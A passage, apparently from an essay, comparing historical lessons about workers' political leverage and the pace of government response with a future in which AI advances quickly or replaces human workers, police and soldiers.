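| Governments gain control sooner when they already own the technology | Private companies own frontier AI | Yes, which suggests slow control |
| Politics takes decades to adjust | Decades' worth of technology could arrive in a few years | As a guide to the time available, only if AI spreads slowly |
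| People gain rights partly because rulers need workers and soldiers | AI could replace both | Not if AI replaces most of them |

How much time governments have to respond depends on how fast AI advances and spreads, while people's bargaining power depends on how much human work it replaces, so one could change without the other. A sudden advance confined to software, for example, might give legislators too little time to respond, but governments would still have to consider what nurses, builders and soldiers wanted because their work would remain as necessary as ever.

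If AI spread slowly but eventually replaced nearly all workers, legislators would have decades to act, and the early years might look much like industrialization. Workers could still strike, and governments would still need their taxes. The comparison would become less reliable as AI took over each kind of work. Police and military work would matter most, because a government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot safely ignore the population they come from.
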